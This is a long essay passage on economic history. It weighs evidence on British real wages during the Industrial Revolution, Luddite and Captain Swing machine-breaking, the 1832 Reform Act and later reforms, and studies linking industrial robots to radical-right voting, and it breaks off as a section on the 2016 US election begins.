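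Earlier studies mostly estimated annual income by multiplying a day's pay by 250 working days, whatever the century. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead uses 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year, and adds the value of their board and lodging, based on the price of a standard basket of food, drink, clothes, fuel and rent. The resulting incomes rise more during the Industrial Revolution than those in the older series. Dividing them by the day wage gives the number of days a day labourer had to work to earn the same amount, which rises from under 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 in the Industrial Revolution.

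The method assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily work, so that both paid the same over a year. Servants on yearly contracts were a shrinking minority, and only 950 of the payments come from the north of England, where wages grew fastest. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either this series or Clark's. But both would make labour's share higher than his own estimate, so he has not chosen the wage data most favourable to his argument.

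None of these series shows average real pay falling between 1780 and 1840. Allen, on the pessimistic side, describes stagnation at a level already higher than almost anywhere else in Europe or Asia. Clark, on the optimistic side, estimates a 46.5% rise, or about 0.6% a year. Both sides accept that average pay stagnated or grew slowly. The collapses in pay happened in particular trades, such as handloom weaving, and in particular counties.

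### Population, dear food and slow machines

Britain's population grew faster in these decades than ever before, peaking at about 1.5% a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated what this did to pay. In simplified form their wage equation is:

*growth of real wages = c − β × growth of population*

Here *c* is the yearly growth in the demand for labour, which they treat as technological progress, and *β* is the percentage by which wages fall when the population rises by 1%. For 1570 to 1760 they estimate *c* at 1.28% and *β* at 3.18. At those values, population growth of 1.5% a year would have cut real wages by about 3.5% a year. For 1761 to 1850 they estimate *c* at 1.65% and *β* at 1.11, and the same population growth would have left real wages almost unchanged. They calculate that real wages would have grown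 by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, instead of 0.15%, without the earlier marriages and lower death rates that caused the population surge.

These simulations are not meant as confident predictions, and *β* is hard to estimate precisely. The model also treats the population surge as coming from outside the economy. This is reasonable for the fall in deaths, which owed much to smallpox vaccination. It is more doubtful for marriage, since couples may have married younger partly because more of them lived on wages. If so, industrial society itself caused some of the pressure on pay. Allen adds that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising in step with output, so population growth alone cannot have held wages down earlier.

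The regional figures support Crafts and Mills better than the simulations do. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of Lancashire grew by about 370% and real wages rose by 23%. In rural Dorset, the population grew by only 80% and real wages fell by 25%. These wage figures are rough because they cover farm labourers and are adjusted with a national price index, as no county index exists. But Dorset, where wages fell, had little new industry. The labourers' wives had already lost their spinning work to machines, and no mills opened there to replace it.

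Food was expensive for much of the period. Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815, and the war and bad harvests pushed up grain prices, with a severe spike in 1800. From 1815 to 1846 the Corn Laws restricted imports of foreign grain, which protected landowners' incomes and kept bread expensive. The Economist attributes the hardship more to food prices than to machines, and the gap between the two kinds of real wage partly supports this view. From 1800 to 1840 the product wage rose by 34% and the consumption wage by 16%, so the cost of living rose by about 15% relative to the price of what Britain produced. Falling export prices account for part of this, and the Corn Laws can't explain what happened before 1815. Expensive bread also doesn't explain why output per worker grew so slowly.

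Allen regards the wars and the Corn Laws as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. This isn't a strong argument, because he fitted the model to a period when food was expensive, so its parameters may include some of the effect of high food prices.

Productivity grew slowly because the new machines were used in so little of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added just 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. This rose to 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.41 from 1850 to 1870, once efficient high-pressure engines had spread to factories, railways and ships. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses a different method and also finds modest growth, with productivity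 rising by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that any growth in wages was an achievement given the surge in population.

Crafts therefore rejects the Industrial Revolution as a template for AI. People who fear AI expect it to raise productivity quickly and shift income away from labour, and in his account neither happened in Britain. He accepts that machines devastated some workers, above all the weavers. His argument removes the best-known national statistic from the pessimists' case, but it also gives optimists little support. If British productivity never grew fast, the period can't show how average wages behave when productivity does.

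### Health, hours and children

Feinstein adjusted his wage series for unemployment, the extra costs of living in towns, and the number of dependants each worker supported, which rose as the population surge made families larger. After these adjustments, an average working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

People also worked longer for their money. A labourer who earns 10% more a year by working 10% more days is paid no more per day, and Humphries and Weisdorf accept that workers' gains probably came from longer working years. It is unclear why people worked more. Some families may have wanted more goods, such as tea, sugar and printed cotton, while others may have had more children to feed or lost the alternatives to wage labour. Even with the extra work, an unskilled man's pay alone could not keep a couple and three children at a modestly respectable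 standard until the nineteenth century.

Children made up part of the difference. In more than 600 autobiographies by working men, Humphries found that boys born during the Industrial Revolution started work at around ten, about a year younger than earlier generations. The 1851 census recorded more than a third of boys and about a fifth of girls aged ten to fourteen as working. An adult wage series leaves out this work, so it can hold steady while a family earns its living with more people working, for more days.

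The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in provincial cities of more than 100,000 people fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 40. The shortage of capital that Allen describes may be part of the reason, because it led Britain to build its new towns cheaply, with poor housing and drains. But the historian Romola Davenport has since shown that deaths among small children rose in the same decades in many kinds of places, including rural ones, and she links the rise to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever. So factories may not have caused much of the deterioration after 1830.

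Average heights, which reflect childhood food and illness, are harder to interpret. Army records suggest that working-class men born after about the 1820s were shorter than those born just before, according to Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory. But soldiers were volunteers, and taller, healthier men had less reason to enlist when civilian work paid better, so recruits would have become shorter even if the population had not. Firmer evidence on children's work and town life suggests that a slow rise in average pay overstates how much better off families were.

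### Why pay rose after the 1840s

The consumption wage in Crafts's table rose by 17% in the 1840s, and British wages grew at least as fast as output for the rest of the century.

In Allen's account, capitalists' savings eventually caught up with the needs of the new technology, and capital and productivity then grew together. His model tracks wages reasonably well up to 1913, decades beyond the data he used to set it up, although its errors grow after 1860. If Crafts is right about labour's share, the shortage of capital was probably milder than Allen believed, but investment must still have mattered. New railways, mills and houses needed people to build them, and the railways and mills also needed people to run them.

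Crafts gives more weight to technology. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 0.92% a year from 1830 to 1860, as steam power spread and small improvements accumulated. New kinds of work also appeared. The share of families supported by lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, while the working-class share stayed at about 61%. This growth in new work was the reinstatement effect on a national scale, though it did little for older weavers.

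The wages of the 1840s don't fit very well with the popular explanation that cheap food raised pay. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, but if cheaper bread had been the main cause, the consumption wage should have risen much faster than the product wage. They rose by 17% and 18% respectively. American grain arrived in large quantities only after 1870, too late to start the growth in pay, though it surely helped to sustain it. So did the emigration of millions of people to North America and Australasia, which left fewer workers competing for jobs at home. Wider voting rights and stronger unions may have helped workers claim a larger share, but most of these changes also came later.

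Accumulation and better technology therefore seem to have caused most of the wage growth, and they did so because machines still needed people to run them. A power loom was useless without somebody to mind it, so every pound that owners reinvested in looms added to the demand for workers. If new machines could run without workers, capitalists could save just as much without adding to that demand, and wages need not catch up.

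## Why did Luddites and Captain Swing rioters break machines?

English workers attacked machinery on a large scale twice before British pay began its steady rise. The Luddites broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms between 1811 and 1816, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. These attacks would only prove that machines made workers poor enough to riot if the rioters were reacting to work that machines had taken, and in 1811 many of them were not.

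### The stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire

The first Luddites made stockings in the villages around Nottingham on stocking frames, hand-operated knitting machines that the trade had used since about 1600. Merchants called hosiers rented out the frames and paid the knitters by the piece. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* lists the knitters' grievances. The hosiers had cut piece rates, sometimes paid in goods instead of money, and hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Some also used extra-wide frames to make sheets of cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into stockings. Knitters thought these "cut-ups" were ruining the trade's reputation as well as its pay.

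Textile workers had tried legal methods for decades. In 1778 a bill to regulate knitters' wages and apprenticeships failed in Parliament, and a crowd destroyed about 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had given evidence against the knitters. In 1809 Parliament repealed the woollen trades' apprenticeship laws, which weavers had been campaigning to extend. One petition reportedly carried more than 130,000 signatures, but petitioners got no meaningful help.

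In February 1811 knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and took out the jack-wires, small parts a frame needed to knit. They left the wires in churches as hostages for fair treatment. On 11 March, after magistrates broke up a protest in Nottingham market place, a crowd smashed about 60 frames in Arnold. The attacks died down over the summer, when the targeted hosiers agreed to restore the old rates, but resumed in the autumn after a bad harvest. In November attackers broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell, though a defender had shot one of them dead. They destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. Later, groups also broke standard frames if the hosier was paying low rates on them or employing women.

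The attackers claimed to follow a General Ludd, named after a Ned Ludd who had supposedly smashed frames in Leicester in 1779. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counts 151 incidents in the East Midlands over the seven most active months, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Almost a quarter were acts other than frame-breaking, such as arson and threatening letters. The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry. In early 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Lord Byron opposed the change, telling the House of Lords that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven the men to break frames.

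### Yorkshire and Lancashire

In Yorkshire the Luddites were mostly croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They were threatened by the gig mill, which raised the surface of the cloth, and the shearing frame, which cut it. According to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), gig mills had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century, so the croppers could see themselves as defending the law.

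The Yorkshire Luddites began their attacks near Huddersfield in February 1812. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked a large mill at Horbury. A few nights later soldiers and workers defended William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died. At the end of the month a group of croppers murdered William Horsfall, another mill owner. Farmers began to fear attacks too. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield who guarded his grain with a gun while his neighbours dismantled their threshing machines. Tomlinson thought no farm worker in the district was out of a job. Somebody burned a threshing machine a few miles away in May, but there was no general attack on the machines.

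In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine-breakers mainly attacked power looms, and their attacks overlapped with food riots. The crowd that rioted over food in Macclesfield on 13 April 1812 included spinners, coal miners and carters, and the same people broke looms at a nearby steam-powered mill the next day. Power looms were still too rare to have taken much of the weavers' work. Weavers had good reason to fear what the machines would do later, but at the time they were hurt more by the price of bread and the loss of foreign markets after Britain's Orders in Council barred trade with Napoleon's France and its allies.

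| Who | Machine | How new it was | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire knitters | Stocking frame | About 200 years old, though use of wide frames was growing | Pay cuts, shoddy goods, untrained labour |
| Yorkshire croppers | Gig mill and shearing frame | Gig mill known since the sixteenth century, shearing frame recent | Loss of a skilled trade |
| Lancashire weavers | Power loom | First commercially successful patent in 1802 | Falling pay, dear food, fear of the factory |
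| Southern farm workers, 1830 | Threshing machine | Invented in 1786 and in some districts for decades | Loss of winter work, low pay |

At the peak of the deployment, the army had 12,000 soldiers in the Luddite districts, more than Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. The authorities hanged Horsfall's killers and other Luddites in January 1813. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook extract, puts the number hanged at sixty to seventy. That may be too high, because the court at Lancaster acquitted dozens. Scattered attacks continued in the Midlands until 1816.

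### Bargaining, politics or poverty?

In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm argues that the Midlands knitters had nothing against machines, and calls their tactic "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so strikes were hard to hold together and strikers were easy to replace. Breaking the frames stopped production even if others were willing to work. Nottingham's town clerk explained in 1814 that a firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike if its knitters mostly owned their own frames, but most firms rented frames out and so controlled their workers. The best way to put pressure on those firms, he said, was to destroy the frames.

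Hobsbawm distinguished this from hostility to labour-saving machines, which he thought was weaker than commonly believed. In Lancashire in 1778 to 1780, for example, rioters spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles, which fitted into a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. His account suits Nottinghamshire very well but Yorkshire much less, because the croppers there wanted to get rid of shearing frames rather than get a better price for working them.

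E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* emphasizes politics. It describes how workers formed themselves into a class and treats Luddism as a turning point, when Parliament was abandoning the old laws on wages and apprenticeship and leaving workers to the free market. This explains why so much petitioning came before the violence, and why croppers cared about a sixteenth-century law. Later historians have mostly kept Thompson's point about custom but dropped his larger account of class formation. Navickas thinks local disputes and long-standing habits of protest explain more than growing class consciousness does.

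None of the knitters' complaints was new in 1811, which Roberts sees as a difficulty for all of these accounts. He adds that village knitters had relied on a "makeshift economy" of small extra sources of support, which was shrinking mainly because of enclosure (the conversion of shared village land into private fields), low poor relief, rising prices and falling wages. This helps explain why a pay cut that a family might once have survived became unbearable. But enclosure had also been going on for decades, so it can't explain why the attacks began in 1811. A trade slump and expensive food fit the timing better. Griffin notes that the main waves of machine-breaking came in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, all of them bad years.

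Binfield argues that the way Luddism ended also shows that machines were not the main cause. The attacks faded after the government withdrew the Orders in Council, food prices eased and some employers made concessions, even though the machines remained. But the government also used spies, soldiers and executions against the Luddites in the same months, and nobody can separate the effect of this repression from that of the economic relief.

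The clearest case of textile workers attacking machines that were taking their work came later, in April 1826, when crowds in and around Blackburn and Accrington destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days. Trade was bad again, but by then power looms were also spreading quickly and handloom weavers' pay had already collapsed.

### The Captain Swing riots

Before machines, farm labourers threshed by hand in barns, beating the grain out of the harvested crop with a jointed stick called a flail. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a workable threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought it in growing numbers after 1810. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker fivefold, and water-powered ones tenfold. Horses, women and boys did the new work. In parishes with machines, unemployment in 1834 was 7.6 percentage points higher in winter than in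 summer, compared with 5.5 points elsewhere.

The Swing riots began in the Elham valley in Kent on 24 August 1830, after a poor harvest. A gang of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers warned local farmers to stop using threshing machines and broke the machines of those who refused. The magistrates feared reprisals, so they gave the first men convicted four days in gaol when they could have transported them for seven years. Workers elsewhere took this as a sign that they were in the right. Threatening letters signed "Swing" followed, and the unrest spread across the south and east, with more than 3,000 incidents. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. They also set fire to farm buildings and demanded higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes (the share of farm produce owed to the Church). The courts hanged 19 people and transported 505 to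 Tasmania. The riots may also have helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832.

The first threshing mill in West Sussex was almost 40 years old when rioters there began breaking threshing machines. Griffin concludes that in many communities labourers seized the chance to attack symbols of their poverty, including the machines. In heavily wooded parts of Hampshire, where farmers seldom used threshing machines, crowds wrecked two workhouses instead.

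The Swing riots stopped machines more effectively than Luddism did. In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the 1840s. Hobsbawm thought this was partly because some farmers also disliked the machines. In Wiltshire, a magistrates' clerk reported that farmers had put theirs out in the open for the crowd to destroy.

### How many riots did a threshing machine cause?

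*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) is the best statistical study of any of these episodes, and covers 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. To locate threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements, mostly for farms for sale or to let with a machine. They added machines listed in Board of Agriculture surveys, then matched the locations to a database of Swing incidents. The chance of at least one riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in the others.

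Their simplest estimate comes from an equation of this form:

*riots in a parish = a + b × recorded threshing machines + effects of population, farm employment, distance from Elham and so on*

Each extra machine in a parish was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. This correlation could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots.

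The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects riots only through its effect on machines. Caprettini and Voth use soil type. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably. Heavy clay soil holds water and is hard to work, so farmers on it grew less wheat and had less use for a threshing machine. Farmers could do little to change their soil, which presumably did not cause riots directly.

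A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

*0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots per machine*

When they compare parishes only within the same region, the figure is 6.6. They also find that heavy soil is not associated with differences in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief, the share of land under cereals or riots before 1830. These checks are reassuring, but the article's earlier discussion paper, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017), argued in a version revised in September 2019 that heavy soil favoured wheat, machines and riots. The reasoning about farming therefore deserves less weight than the correlation.

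The instrumental estimate is about seventeen times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference partly to farmers who avoided machines for fear of trouble, and mainly to missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, about one in nine. Random measurement errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, and an instrument usually corrects this.

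Machines missing from the records cause a different kind of error. Suppose 90 out of 200 parishes have one threshing machine each, every machine causes exactly one riot, and there are no other riots. The 100 parishes on light soil have 54 of the machines, and the 100 on heavy soil have 36. If newspapers mention one machine in nine, historians know of six on light soil and four on heavy soil.

The ten parishes with a known machine have one riot each, and the other 190 have 80 riots between them, or 0.42 each. The simple comparison therefore gives 0.58 riots per machine, which is too low but not absurd. The instrument divides the parishes differently, into one group with 54 riots and six known machines and another with 36 riots and four known machines. Dividing the difference of 18 riots by the difference of two machines gives nine riots per machine, when the true answer is one.

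So missing records can explain most of the gap, but mainly because they inflate the larger estimate. *Using Digitized Newspapers to Address Measurement Error in Historical Data* explains that errors in yes-or-no data are always related to the true value, contrary to the textbook assumption. Here, records can only miss a machine in a parish that has one. If newspapers recorded one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine, which is less than twice the simple estimate and much more believable.

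The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine implies an impossible total. The study has about 600 recorded machines, which at that rate would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place in these parishes. Attributing some of the 3,800 to thousands of unrecorded machines doesn't lower the total. Chance could explain the excess, since the estimate's margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5. At the low end, machines would have caused roughly 1,900 riots, almost two-thirds of those that took place. The estimate also reflects only the parishes where soil determined whether farmers bought a machine, and those may have been unusually tense.

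Soil may also have affected riots in some other way. Wheat districts on light soil may have had larger farms, with more men who depended on being hired by the day, and Caprettini and Voth do not compare farm sizes. Part of the link between machines and riots is also automatic, because rioters could break threshing machines only in parishes that had them. But attacks on threshing machines were only about a sixth of all incidents, so this can't be the main reason. There is good evidence that machines made riots more likely, but the figure of 6.5 riots per machine is not well supported.

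### Why some places with machines stayed quiet

Soil had no measurable effect on unrest before 1830, even though threshing machines had been spreading quickly for twenty years. Caprettini and Voth present this as evidence that wheat districts were not naturally riotous. It also suggests that resentment of the machines turned into riots only in a bad year. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry" for a fire to start.

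Machines were less likely to lead to riots where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the farther half. They think labourers near the towns could move to them instead of fighting. Tomlinson's calm in 1812 fits this, since he farmed in an industrial district where he saw no farm workers without jobs. But the two halves also differed in wages, crops and type of farming, any of which might have contributed to the difference.

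The link was also clearly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Before enclosure, a labourer might have kept a cow or a few sheep on the common, which gave the family something to live on in a winter without threshing work. Afterwards the family had only wages. The measure of enclosure is rough, because it gives every parish in a district the same value. For both comparisons Caprettini and Voth had to use the simple method, because the soil instrument is too weak within half the sample, and they call the results suggestive. Roberts's work on the Nottinghamshire knitters, which uses quite different evidence, supports the finding on enclosure.

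### The objection from timing

The Economist argues that the riots don't show that machines made workers poor. By its account, England had fewer riots at the start of the nineteenth century, when pay stagnated during Engels' pause, than in later decades, when pay was rising fast. If machines had been making workers poor, the worst unrest should have come during the pause.

The early figures are too incomplete for a firm comparison. Caprettini and Voth's search of newspapers found only 69 attacks on machines in all of England and Wales between 1758 and 1829, but Roberts found more than that in the East Midlands alone in seven months. The Swing riots, which Caprettini and Voth call the largest wave of unrest in English history, took place from 1830 to 1832, several years before the pause ended by Allen's dates.

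The objection also assumes that unrest should follow the national average wage. Machines hurt particular trades and counties, and in places such as rural Dorset real wages fell while the national average rose. Protest requires organisation, which is easier for people who have some money and hope. This may be why the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only in the 1840s, when wages had begun to grow. Strikes had become easier to organise by then, so workers had less need to bargain by riot.

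The Economist is right, however, that unrest is a poor measure of hardship. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* estimates that there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed up to a million people, and that most were skilled men defending a protected trade. It compares them to graduates who worry about AI but hardly noticed supermarket self-checkouts. The women who spun yarn by hand lost far more work than the croppers did. Crowds attacked spinning machines in Lancashire and Somerset between 1768 and 1781, but there was no uprising on the scale of 1812 when hand spinning disappeared from villages in the rest of the country.

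## Has mechanisation led to revolution, reform or a change in how people vote?

### The Reform Act of 1832

The Swing riots may also have helped to change how Britain chose its government. Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote. Most seats in the House of Commons belonged to market towns and villages, and Liverpool was the only growing industrial city outside London with MPs. Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, still had two. The Great Reform Act of 1832 moved seats from places like Dunwich to the industrial cities and the counties. It also gave the vote to men in the towns who occupied property worth £10 a year. The electorate roughly doubled, to between 4 and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still had no vote.

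The riots peaked between two general elections, so researchers can compare how nearby places voted before and after. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, formed a government under Earl Grey in November 1830. He told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". On 22 March 1831 his reform bill passed its main vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. Grey asked the King for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The share of English seats held by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9% to 56.6%.

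Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and estimated an equation of this form:

*reformers' share of a constituency's seats in 1831 = a + b × riots within 10 km + effects of earlier results, patronage, local occupations and so on*

Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of reformers elected. That share was 5.2 points higher in the top quarter of constituencies, which had at least 12 riots nearby, than in the bottom quarter, which had one at most. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the national swing, although their own figures (5.2 points out of 13.7) come closer to two-fifths. Two checks support the result. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before the peak of the unrest,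 and riots 50 to 75 km away made no measurable difference in 1831.

Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole swing. One of them uses the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began according to their data, as an instrumental variable for the number of riots nearby. This works only if nothing else that influenced opinion spread along the same roads that winter. Aidt and Franck accept that they cannot entirely rule out such an influence, so the smaller estimate is safer.

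They attribute the swing to fear, arguing that voters who had seen burning barns chose reform to prevent something worse. But some farmers had sided with the rioters, so sympathy could explain part of the swing. Election results can't show how much each motive contributed.

Aidt and Franck's later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), compares how MPs voted on 22 March 1831 with the violence, public meetings and petitions in their constituencies, and with what each MP stood to gain or lose from the bill. Violence in towns had some influence on MPs, but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more. MPs from counties that would gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Aidt and Franck calculate that it would have failed without these influences. But the bill passed by one vote, so even a small influence could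 have been decisive. The calculation therefore shows that each influence existed, but little about its size.

The two studies are consistent if the riots influenced voters rather than sitting MPs. Most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented, and could think of rural arson as a matter for magistrates. The voters lived near it, and a few weeks after the vote on reform they replaced many of the MPs who had opposed it. Neither study shows that the rioters got what they wanted. The same Whig government that carried reform put down the riots, with the tacit support of the Tories. The concession went to property owners in the towns, who had organised and petitioned but taken no part in the arson. When the House of Lords held up the bill, it took another wave of unrest in the industrial towns in May 1832, partly organised by middle-class reformers, to get it passed.

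Mechanisation was only one cause of this, because the rioters had many grievances besides threshing machines. It probably did more for reform by enlarging Manchester and Leeds, whose wealthy manufacturers had no MPs, than by taking away the labourers' winter work.

### Factory children, Chartists and trade unions

The reformed Parliament soon passed the Factory Act of 1833, the British law that resulted most directly from mechanisation. It barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and sent inspectors to check. An 1847 law limited women and teenagers to ten hours. Children had worked long before there were mills, but mill workers had to keep pace with a steam engine that ran for twelve or more hours a day. They campaigned for the laws alongside Tory landowners and clergymen who disliked manufacturers. The laws did nothing for people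 whom machines had displaced, and in 1835 the Commons voted down a bill to set minimum rates for handloom weavers.

Parliament also replaced the old system of poor relief in 1834, intending that able-bodied people should get help only inside a workhouse. Anger at this law helped to create Chartism, which demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes to Parliament. Weavers and stocking-knitters were prominent in the movement, so mechanisation certainly led some people to join. But the Chartists' largest genuine petition, with about 3.3 million signatures, came in 1842, during a deep slump that hit factory workers too. That summer strikers in Lancashire stopped the mills by pulling the plugs from the steam boilers. They wanted to reverse a pay cut, and many also wanted the Charter, but they did not want to get rid of the engines. Parliament rejected all three national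 petitions, and soldiers killed more than twenty Chartists at Newport in 1839. Most working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, nearly twenty years after the movement had collapsed, when pay was rising and both parties hoped to win them over.

Trade unions gained legal rights in a similar way. Parliament repealed the ban on workers' combinations in 1824, but in 1834 a court still sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing an oath to their union. Unions gained secure legal status only in 1871, and the right to picket peacefully in 1875. By then their members had votes. The strongest unions belonged to engineers, cotton spinners and miners, in trades that machinery had created or enlarged. Mechanisation therefore helped unions win legal rights mainly by creating jobs in which a strike could hurt an employer. This is why some economists think workers'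 political influence depends on employers needing their labour.

### Silesia in 1844 and Europe in 1848

In June 1844 weavers in Peterswaldau and Langenbielau, two villages in Prussian Silesia, wrecked the houses and stores of merchants who had cut their rates. Troops fired on the crowd and killed eleven people. Heinrich Heine wrote a poem and Karl Marx an article about the rising, which became the standard image of workers ruined by machines, although Silesia had hardly any power looms. The weavers competed with machine-made cloth from elsewhere, mainly Britain, and with one another in overcrowded villages where some still owed dues to landlords. Their quarrel with the merchants over rates resembles that of the Nottinghamshire knitters. Harvests had not yet failed, so food prices explain less in 1844 than in 1848.

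Revolutions broke out across much of Europe in early 1848, from Palermo and Paris to Vienna and Berlin. Potato blight had struck in 1845 and the grain harvest failed in 1846, so bread was very expensive by the spring of 1847. Families who spent most of their income on food stopped buying cloth and furniture, which put craftsmen out of work. The economists Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer compared 27 European countries and argued in 2001 that this short-term misery, and the fear of it, triggered the revolutions. Other historians give more weight to radical ideas and to the long decline of the craft trades, which had too many apprentices and faced growing competition from factories. Some crowds attacked machines. In Germany, grinders at Solingen destroyed iron foundries whose castings undercut their work, and boatmen on the Rhine fired at steamships.

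The geography of the 1848 revolutions is evidence against machines as their main cause. Britain was the most mechanised country in the world and had a large Chartist demonstration but no revolution. Belgium, the most industrial country on the Continent, had no revolution either. Slow industrial change probably explains who fought in 1848 better than it explains why the revolutions broke out that year. Most of them failed within eighteen months, though some reforms survived, including the end of peasants' feudal dues in the Habsburg lands.

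### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots spread through western European factories from the 1990s, in countries where every adult citizen could vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) uses a large survey of individuals to study how this affected voting in 13 of those countries between 1999 and 2015.

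Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs a person of a given age, sex and education would probably have held in the same region before the robots came. They combined this with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in the country that year. Comparing people by their current jobs would have been misleading, because robots may already have pushed the people they hurt most into other work. For example, someone who delivers parcels near a car plant today might have worked on its assembly line a generation earlier.

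People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. Such parties averaged about 5% support in the sample. If the two groups were equally far above and below that average, about 3% of the less exposed and 7% of the more exposed would have voted for the radical right. The more exposed were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

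The effect remains when Anelli and colleagues adjust for hostility to immigrants, worry about status and exposure to globalisation. That adjustment may remove part of the effect, because they also found that exposure to robots makes people more hostile to immigrants. A larger doubt is that the measure of exposure depends on guessing what jobs people would have had. The political scientist Piero Stanig, one of the three researchers, told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that assessing a worker's vulnerability is "definitely tricky". He also warned against treating economic distress as the only or main explanation of the radical right's success.

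The left gained less from robots than might be expected, since people who lose good jobs have reason to vote for parties that promise to tax the winners. *We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, found no gain for the left and signs of a loss for its mainstream parties. In their later study the radical left did gain, but less than the radical right. They suggest that mainstream parties of left and right had come to offer similar economic policies, and that promises of compensation had lost credibility after the financial crisis. They also suggest that nationalists, who offered protection from global forces in general, appealed to people who could not tell whether a robot or a Chinese import had cost them their job. In one experiment they cite, people asked to plan layoffs chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason was new labour-saving technology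 than when it was a general restructuring.

Weaker unions may be another reason. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that it fell more where exposure to robots was greater. Jobs moved from the industries that bought robots, which had strong unions, to others with weak ones, while membership within the robot-buying industries did not clearly fall. Victorian machinery had the opposite effect because it gathered workers into mills and engineering shops where they could organise.

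*The "Losers of Automation"*, a study of European survey data, found that the risk of automation raised support for the radical right among people who described themselves as coping on their present income. Like the croppers of 1812, they still had something to lose. The poorest people were not the most attracted to these parties. Researchers disagree about whether income support reduces the effect. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* suggests that a strong welfare state can weaken the effect, but other political scientists have found that benefits did little to keep displaced workers from supporting populist parties.

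### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied similar reasoning to the American election of 2016. They measured the growth of robot use between 2011 and 2015 in 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market:

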